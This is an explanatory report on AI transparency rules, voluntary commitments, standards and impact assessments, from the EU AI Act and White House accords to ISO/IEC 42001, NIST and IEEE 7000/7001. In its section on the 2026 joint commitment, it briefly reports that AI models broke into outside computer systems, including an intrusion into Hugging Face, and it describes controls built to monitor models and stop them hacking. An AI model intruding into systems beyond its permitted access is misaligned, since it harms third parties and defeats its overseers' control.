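# Transparent standards and norms for AI development, and their relation to ethical and social impact assessment

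## What standards, norms and impact assessments are

The rules on how companies and public bodies should build and use artificial intelligence (AI) include laws passed by legislatures, standards published by technical bodies and developers' own policies. Many contain a transparency requirement, a duty to disclose information about an AI system or its developer to the public, a regulator or the people affected. Some also call for an impact assessment, a structured study of how a system may affect individuals, groups and society. Assessors normally carry out this study before anyone uses the system and update it later.

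People use these words loosely, and a document can move from one category to another over the years. To see the differences, suppose a software company, the vendor, sells a program that reads CVs, scores every applicant and gives the recruiter a ranked list. A supermarket chain buys it.

### What each instrument requires of the vendor

A principle states a value in general terms. *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (Schiff, Rakova and Ayesh, 2021) reviewed sets of AI principles, including Google's first, which contained a commitment to avoid creating or reinforcing bias. A vendor that adopts this principle still has to decide which groups of applicants to compare and how large a gap between them it will tolerate.

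A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, written or unwritten, that may have no legal force. For example, many AI developers publish a model card with a new model, which is a document describing the model, its intended use, test results and limits. A vendor that releases a model without one may break no law, but a careful customer will wonder why it is missing.

A standard is a set of requirements or guidance for repeated use, issued by a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Some of these bodies' standards cover the AI system, such as how to test whether it copes with unusual input. Others cover how the vendor is run, such as whether it puts someone in charge of risk, keeps records and reviews them.

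A law binds the vendor whether or not it agrees, and an authority can penalise a breach. An impact assessment is a task that a law or standard may require, or that a company may do unprompted. For the CV program, the assessors would ask who could be harmed, which might include parents with career breaks or people with employment gaps due to illness. They would then judge how likely and how serious the harm is, and write down what the vendor or the supermarket chain will change.

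### Voluntary and binding, process and outcome

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) classes principles, company policies and standards as voluntary, and only laws and regulations as binding in themselves. A voluntary standard can still become hard to avoid if customers insist on a certificate or a law refers to it. The European Union has formalised the second route through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the law. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that it complies.

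Schiff argues that this arrangement transfers power from legislators, who answer to voters, to technical bodies that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured by industry. These bodies are left to make the hard choices, such as what counts as fair. Until recently, there was little law on the most capable general-purpose models that could refer to a standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

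Standards also differ in what they prescribe. A process standard prescribes steps, such as documenting where the training data came from, consulting the people affected and carrying out an assessment, while an outcome standard prescribes a result and leaves the method open. Schiff gives the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework as an example of a process standard. Pure outcome standards for AI are rarer. The closest are ISO documents on robustness and bias, but these often don't set a numerical threshold.

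An auditor can check fairly easily whether a vendor took the steps that a process standard prescribes, but the vendor can take them all and still sell a biased program. An outcome standard tests the result directly, so vendors may try to game it. Suppose a program must shortlist women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. If it shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7 and the program fails. The vendor could retrain the program, or it could raise the ratio to 0.8 and pass by adding three women to the bottom of the list, where recruiters seldom look. Many standards combine the two types, partly because each can fail on its own.

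### Who receives the information

A duty to disclose is of little use unless it specifies who receives the disclosure, because different recipients need different information. A rejected applicant wants to be told that software ranked her and, in plain words, why she ranked low. A regulator investigating a complaint needs test data and system logs. Researchers, journalists and prospective customers need figures they can compare across vendors.

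The IEEE's transparency standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, builds this difference into its design. *Standards, frameworks, and legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency* (Lund and Bevara, 2025) describes the standard as having a series of transparency levels. The lowest give ordinary users a manual or a simple explanation. Safety certifiers and accident investigators need the upper levels, which give access to logs, system behaviour and training data. Separating the audiences also eases a conflict that Lund and Bevara find throughout the field, between openness and the protection of privacy and trade secrets. A vendor can show a regulator in confidence what it would never publish, but then nobody outside the regulator's office can check the material.

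### From environmental statements to AI principles

Impact assessment is older than the AI industry, which has now adopted it. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before they approved a major project such as a dam or a highway. Many other countries copied the idea. American courts later confirmed that the act lets an agency go ahead with a damaging project once it has studied and disclosed the harm.

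Privacy regulators adapted the method in the 1990s, when government departments were moving their records into databases. The United States made privacy impact assessments compulsory for many federal systems in 2002. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required a data protection impact assessment whenever handling personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

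Between roughly 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and professional associations first responded to public worry about biased and intrusive AI systems with statements of ethical principle. Schiff and colleagues recount that dozens of firms, along with non-governmental organisations and governments, had produced such documents by 2020. Critics then complained that little had changed in the products, and some accused firms of "ethics washing", meaning publishing principles to protect their reputation and keep regulators away.

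Schiff and colleagues offer six explanations for this gap between principles and practice, and the CV program can illustrate each of them. The first is financial incentives. The vendor earns money by selling licences, and testing for bias delays the sale. The second is the complexity of the harm. One biased program at one employer does limited harm, but if half the employers in a city use it, the same people may find no work anywhere, and no engineer looking at a single product will see that. Third, the professions struggle to understand each other. An engineer picks one measure of fairness and codes it, while a social scientist knows that fairness is contested and may offer nothing that anyone could code. Fourth, responsibility is divided, so engineers expect executives to handle social questions and executives expect the compliance office to. Fifth, knowledge gets lost between teams because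 the software process has a way to flag bugs but not ethical worries. Sixth, researchers have proposed so many toolkits and checklists that a firm can hardly tell which of them work.

Schiff and colleagues describe a company as a set of competing coalitions, some of which care about ethics and some of which do not, and they reject the view that firms are simply cynical. That seems fair, but the article reviews literature and company documents, and it explains the gap between principles and practice without measuring it. It can show that Vodafone, SAP and IBM had written down specific actions or committees while Salesforce and others had stayed with abstract commitments, but not whose products got better. Schiff and colleagues single out impact assessment as a promising remedy.

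### The categories of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned part of this into law, and its vocabulary has spread well beyond Europe. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's legal definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name. This applies even if the system or model is free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private non-professional use. The software vendor is therefore a provider, and the supermarket chain is a deployer. If the chain wrote its own program and ran it under its own name, it would be both.

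The Act then classifies AI systems by use. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its purpose as a serious risk to health, safety or rights, or if it forms part of certain regulated products. Recruitment is on the list, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples. A tool that ranks CVs is high-risk even if the recruiter may override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. A program that only schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps job seekers improve their own CVs falls outside the category. All three might use the same underlying technology, but their classification depends on how much the output affects someone's chance of getting the job.

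The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The vendor, for example, might buy access to a large language model instead of training one. The model's developer has separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. These duties are heavier for models that pose "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale harm arising from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models.

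Only certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A public hospital that uses the CV program to hire nurses would have to carry one out. The supermarket chain would not, although it may still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The law firm Freshfields describes the fundamental rights assessment as broader, because it extends beyond risks to personal data to matters such as free expression and access to justice.

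None of the high-risk duties applies to the vendor yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites the delay in standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out that month and the others were still in development.

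### How disclosure is supposed to lower risk

Publishing a number does not by itself make anyone safer. The most useful account of what has to happen next comes from outside AI. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, compared eight American disclosure systems and described an "action cycle" that runs from the discloser to the user of the information and back. Their diagram has six parts. Condensed to five steps and applied to the CV program, the cycle looks like this:

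1. The developer produces the information. The vendor tests how often its program shortlists men and women, or younger and older applicants.
2. The developer publishes it, in a form that allows comparison with rival programs.
3. Someone able to act understands it. The supermarket's purchasing manager, say, sees that this program does worse than two others.
4. That party acts. The manager buys elsewhere, or a regulator opens an investigation.
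5. The developer notices and changes its conduct. The vendor retrains the program to win its customers back.

A legislature can compel the first two steps, but the other three depend on what people choose to do, so Fung and colleagues call the signal from a disclosure rule ambiguous. A factory subject to an emissions cap must stay below it, whereas one that only has to report its emissions can decide how to respond.

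Their simplest example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window since 1997. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, understand it immediately and can easily go elsewhere, and the owner sees the takings fall. Job applicants are much worse placed. Few can turn down an employer over its software, and Fung and colleagues report that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact partly because workers had so little choice about where to work. In hiring, steps three and four will mostly fall to corporate buyers, regulators, journalists and lawyers. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) give such third parties a central role in translating complex data, but warn that these parties may have different agendas from the people they claim to represent.

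Disclosure rules can also change behavior before anything is published. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first emissions figures became public. A vendor that expects to publish its shortlisting rates may likewise fix its program beforehand, and the rule will then have worked even if nobody reads the figures. This makes the effect of a disclosure rule harder to measure, since a lack of readers does not prove that it failed.

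Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosures that have effects from those that are effective, meaning that they significantly advance the policy's aim. If the supermarket chain drops the program after a bad report but returns to recruiters who are just as biased, the disclosure has changed the chain's behaviour without helping any applicant.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, later extended the analysis to eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. In their 2013 article, they also said that a government should look for another tool when there is no agreed measure, the risk is hard to explain clearly, or the agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. The lack of an agreed measure is a serious difficulty for AI because the common measures of fairness trade off against one another. Two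 vendors can each publish a truthful figure on a different measure, and the purchasing manager cannot tell from these figures which program treats applicants better.

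## Principles and voluntary commitments

A company can usually drop a voluntary commitment without paying a fine. Governments and international bodies have still persuaded AI developers to sign many of them, and some of these texts have more influence than their legal status alone would give them.

### How a promise without legal force can bind

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking program publicly promises to test every new version for differences in how it ranks men and women, and to post the results, though no law requires this. If the vendor then skips a version, a journalist or a rival may notice the missing results and embarrass the vendor. They can do so only because the promise is easy to check, whereas nobody could show that the vendor had broken a promise to "take fairness seriously".

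A customer has more power to enforce the promise than a journalist does. If the supermarket chain copies the promise into its purchase contract, skipping a test becomes a breach, and the chain can sue. A government department that buys a lot of software can impose the same clause on every vendor that wants its business. Once most of its competitors have signed, a vendor that hasn't will have to explain why.

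Consumer law can also make a company liable for its promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers about something that matters to them, and a broken public promise can qualify. The usual precedents involve privacy policies. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. The settlement put the company under a legal order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. AI developers run a similar risk, but only if their promises are specific enough to be broken.

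A government sometimes has other ways to hurt a company that declines to make a voluntary commitment. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), this effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this turned a "voluntary framework" for vetting new models into a de facto licensing system. That August, officials discussed an evaluation framework with the main developers but declined to publish it, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling". The framework may well bind the companies, but outsiders can't hold anyone to it without seeing what it requires.

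Finally, a legislature may take up the promise and make it a duty. Defenders of voluntary texts rely heavily on this last route.

### The OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. All its members adhere to them, as do the EU and some non-members such as Argentina and Brazil. The G20 drew on them for its own principles in 2019. Five of the OECD principles concern AI itself: inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five are policy recommendations for governments, such as funding research and training workers.

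The transparency principle is more concrete than the others. Under it, those who build or run AI systems should tell people when they are dealing with one, and give anyone harmed by a decision, such as a rejected job applicant, enough information to challenge it. But the amount of information depends on the context and the state of the art, and a plain explanation of a decision is expected only where it is feasible and useful. The principle does not require companies to publish any particular document. Adhering governments make a political commitment, and each decides what to ask of its own companies.

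UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership behind its text. All 193 of its member states at the time, which did not include the United States, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is much longer than the OECD's and covers policy areas such as gender, the environment and education. A few of its provisions are blunt: nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and no state should grant an AI system legal personality. It also calls for ethical impact assessments, for which UNESCO later published a tool. But it addresses states, which are expected to report to UNESCO on what they have done. A software vendor has to publish something only if its own government turns the Recommendation into a rule.

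In October 2023, the G7's Hiroshima Process, named after that year's summit in Japan, produced a code of conduct for organisations building the most advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, watching for misuse, securing the models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting personal data. Another is publishing a report with every significant new release that describes the system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

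At first nobody checked whether companies followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for it, in effect a long questionnaire. About twenty organisations responded in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The questions cover how an organisation defines and classifies risks, outside testing, security and how it handles incidents. The OECD publishes the answers online.

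That makes it the only one of the three schemes in which a company reports publicly on its own practices. But participation is voluntary, companies write the reports in their own words, and no one grades them. This makes developers hard to compare. If one reports that it uses outside experts "where appropriate" and another that it does so "regularly", a purchasing manager can't tell which of them tests more.

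### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to:

- test their models for dangerous capabilities by attacking them, known as red-teaming, with outside testers as well as their own;
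- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests;
- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand it.

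The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to any model companies were already selling. The September version set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept their word. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. That is a fair amount of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributes much of it to vague wording in the commitments.

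The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13. The results for single indicators are more informative than the averages:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
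| Red-team for all the risks listed | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Share non-public risk information with government | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reports what its models can do, which also helps its marketing. Companies did worse on promises that cost money or invite scrutiny. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports. The second-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That result is harder to excuse, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

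Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, but their average of 92 per cent is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and so passed with nothing to mark. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have done the work without writing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights. But for each of the three indicators for weight security, at least one company had disclosed something, so some disclosure was possible. Some scores were also generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse there.

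An earlier check that didn't depend on public documents had similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing and public reporting.

It is harder to say whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69 and the next eight 45. Peer pressure could explain this pattern, and so could selection, if the companies that signed first were already doing most of what they promised. Wang and colleagues lean towards selection for the early signatories, but they can't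 separate the two explanations because they have no scores from before July 2023. They mainly recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the company's role, and come with public evidence, such as a progress report after six months.

### The joint commitment of 2026

The next major White House text appeared on 29 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into outside computer systems. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House has since listed as SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the text the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

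Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
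3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the problems get fixed.

The design comes from corporate finance, where internal controls, internal audit, outside auditors and a board committee check one another. It is narrower than the 2023 text and does not cover bias, privacy or children. Its four points do not include a public report, and the findings go to the board. It therefore provides for less public evidence than Wang and colleagues had recommended a year earlier.

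The accord has become more precise since it was signed. It originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, but they could not check compliance with most of the 2023 text.

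The commitments still have gaps. The auditor may be in place a month before the standards are, and the standards are the company's own. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" hold the board committee's first review by the end of January. That commitment is even weaker, because a company that tries to meet the date and misses it has still kept its promise.

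The agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC, the agency best placed to treat a broken promise as deception. The omission does not affect the FTC's power, which comes from statute, but companies may take it as a sign that the FTC is unlikely to act. Private lawsuits put more immediate pressure on developers. OpenAI already faces a class action under existing law over its model's intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

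Opinions on the accord differ even among those who welcomed it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risk.

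### Mittelstadt's argument, and a test of the reply

New AI principles continue to appear. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III.

The best-known case against relying on such texts is an article by the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt counted at least 84 sets of AI principles and observed that they were converging on something close to the classic principles of medical ethics, such as respect for autonomy, avoiding harm and fairness. Medicine has made principles like these work reasonably well. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things that made this possible:

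- **A common aim.** Doctors owe a duty to the patient. The engineers behind the CV program work for the vendor, and the applicants are strangers to them.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, while software developers come from many backgrounds and share no comparable tradition.
- **Methods for applying principles.** Hospitals have ethics committees, case law and established procedures. The engineers behind the CV program have no such help in choosing a measure of fairness.
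- **Accountability.** A doctor who betrays a patient can lose the licence to practise. A developer who ignores the company's principles can carry on working.

Mittelstadt argues that agreement on principles may even do harm because it hides disagreement about what words such as "fairness" mean. His proposed remedies include binding accountability for organisations and perhaps licences for developers of high-risk systems.

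The scores for the 2023 commitments fit this argument fairly well. Companies scored highest on the promises that suited their commercial interests, and the researchers had trouble agreeing on what some of the promises meant.

Defenders of voluntary texts reply that later laws take wording from them. When the first White House commitments came out, the Center for AI Safety wrote in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* that it hoped they would prepare the way for binding ones. The 2026 accord states that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. In one very clear precedent, the EU AI Act's definition of an "AI system" follows the OECD's almost word for word. However, a definition is an easy case because it doesn't require anyone to do anything.

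In July 2023 the signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for their proprietary and unreleased model weights, which included limiting access to staff who needed it and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. Three months later the G7 included a similar item as the sixth action in its Hiroshima code. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies had already agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish such frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under SB 53, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures its "unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

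California's SB 53 covers security and keeps some of the wording of the voluntary commitments. A developer must publish its approach to security and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. However, the law omits the commitments' specific measures, such as restricting access to those who need it and running an insider-threat programme. A developer with modest security can comply by describing it and doing what it describes, and may redact details that would help an attacker.

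The resemblance doesn't prove that the commitment caused the law, since anyone drafting a bill on advanced AI in 2025 would probably have thought of stolen weights. The act's findings are better evidence. In them, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. California's lawmakers made an existing practice compulsory, much as the reply predicts. This is consistent with Mittelstadt's claim, which was only that principles are not enough by themselves, since it took legislation to add accountability.

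Legislation does not always follow voluntary commitments. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress has yet to pass any. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. The accord may even help prevent a law, as critics of ethics washing would expect, because a president who wants no new AI law can now point to its six signatures.

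## Technical and management standards

Unlike most voluntary promises, a claim to follow a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 commits a vendor to keeping certain records, which an auditor can ask to see. There are now so many AI standards that choosing among them is itself a problem. Schiff drew on an analysis of more than 500 of them and found that many overlap or compete.

### How a standard is made

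Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. In July 2026 it had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. A new standard normally goes through five stages:

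1. A national body proposes a topic. The members vote on it, and enough of them must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies comment and the group revises the draft until the committee reaches consensus. ISO defines this as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so one unhappy country can't block the text.
4. The national bodies collect comments at home and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
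5. The experts deal with the remaining comments, and ISO publishes the standard after a final vote. It can skip that vote if nothing technical has changed.

The whole process often takes about three years.

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop the standards for the EU AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The stages are much the same, but larger countries' votes count for more, and the national bodies of all 34 member countries must adopt the finished standard unchanged.

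EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to be finished, and took more than two years to go from accepted proposal to citation in the EU's Official Journal. JTC 21 had accepted the proposal by September 2024, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The twelve-week public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. The Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October.

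The experts come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. Their employers usually pay for their time and travel, so a large software company can spare someone for three years of meetings, but a vendor with forty staff probably can't, and a charity for job seekers is even less likely to manage it. The EU tries to correct this with grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. According to the European Commission, the average yearly grant ranges from €366,000 for the trade unions' body to €1.65 million for the small firms' body. These grants have to cover the organisations' standards work in every field.

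### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can adopt it, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*.

The vendor would first decide which products and offices the management system covers. Senior managers would then adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. Staff would assess the risks of each AI system, decide how to treat them and check that the treatment works. Once the management system is running, the vendor must audit itself at planned intervals, report the results to management and correct what it finds.

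An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. The vendor may omit controls, but it must write a "statement of applicability" in which it lists those it has adopted and justifies each omission. An auditor will ask for this document early, together with the risk assessments, training records, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews.

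Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these bodies. Auditors first read the vendor's documents to see whether it is ready, then return to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among the first large companies to announce that they had been certified.

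A purchasing manager should read the scope line on such a certificate, since the certificate may cover one product line but not another. It certifies the management system, so it is not evidence that the CV program treats applicants well.

### One requirement, from clause to auditor's question

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must document the result and take it into account in its risk assessment. Clause 8.4 requires it to carry out these assessments at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change, and to keep the results of each one. Four controls in the annex add detail, and ISO/IEC 42005, a separate guidance document, explains how to do the assessment.

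The vendor turns the clauses into its own procedure. For example, it might decide to assess the CV program every January and before any change to the ranking model, and make the head of product responsible for signing off. The standard leaves the interval and the signatory to the organisation, so the vendor must then follow the procedure it has set.

An auditor arrives in October and opens the release log before looking at the procedure. She sees that the engineers retrained the ranking model in June, so she asks to see that release's impact assessment and to know who approved it. If the most recent assessment dates from January, the vendor has broken clause 8.4 and its own procedure. She records a nonconformity, and the vendor must do the missing assessment, find out why nobody noticed, and show that this won't happen again.

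Suppose instead that the June assessment exists. It found that the program ranks parents with career breaks lower than similar applicants, and the head of product accepted the risk. The auditor can check that the vendor included this finding in its risk assessment and that the right person made the decision under the vendor's own criteria. She cannot fail the vendor for the size of the gap, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on it. The standard also lets the vendor decide which outside parties should see the assessment, so the supermarket chain may receive the certificate without learning that the program ranks these parents lower.

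### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its framework in January 2023, after Congress had asked for one. It is free and voluntary, and it has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

- Govern covers the organisation as a whole: its policies, who answers for what, and whether staff can raise concerns. It runs through the other three.
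- Map sets out the context of one system. The vendor would write down what the CV program is for, who will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure tests the system for the risks that came out of the mapping. One subcategory asks for an evaluation of fairness and bias, with documented results.
- Manage is where someone acts on the results. The vendor ranks the risks, decides whether to release the program at all, and arranges a way to switch it off if it misbehaves.

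The order matters because a team can only measure what it has mapped. If nobody at the vendor thought of career breaks during mapping, the bias test will probably only compare men with women and older applicants with younger ones.

The evidence that an organisation follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is whatever the organisation chooses to write down. NIST suggests documents in a companion "playbook" but does not inspect them or issue certificates. When a vendor says it follows the framework, a customer therefore has to ask which subcategories the vendor applied and what it produced for each.

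Other rules can give the framework more force. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Texas vendors therefore have a legal reason to keep records that NIST only recommends.

### IEEE 7000 and 7001

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework start from an organisation and its risks, while IEEE 7000, published in 2021, starts from the values of the people a product will affect. Before designing the product, the team asks these people, or others who can speak for them, what they stand to gain or lose. It examines the answers using ethical theories concerned with consequences, duties, and effects on people's character. It then ranks the values and records them in a register.

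The next steps turn values into requirements and tests. For the CV program, the register might contain "a fair chance for people returning to work". From this the team derives a requirement that a career break alone must not lower an applicant's score, and from that a test with pairs of CVs that differ only in the break. The main evidence is this chain of records, which a reviewer can use to trace a line in the specification back to the value behind it, or to find values that never became requirements.

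A company can claim conformity with IEEE 7000 or pay an assessor to confirm it. IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, uses separate criteria on accountability, bias, transparency and privacy. A review of such criteria, summarised in the IEEE Computer Society's *AI Is Everywhere* (2025), stressed that people must judge how much transparency is appropriate in a given case.

IEEE 7001, also from 2021, lets a team measure transparency. It distinguishes five audiences: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each has its own scale from 0 to 5, so Lund and Bevara's picture of a single ladder, with users at the bottom and investigators at the top, simplifies it somewhat. For users, who in this case are the recruiters, the scale looks roughly like this:

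| Level | What the recruiter gets from the CV program |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a short explanation of what the program just did, such as why it put an applicant ninth |
| 4 | On request, an answer about a hypothetical case, such as where she would rank without the career break |
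| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to what the recruiter needs |

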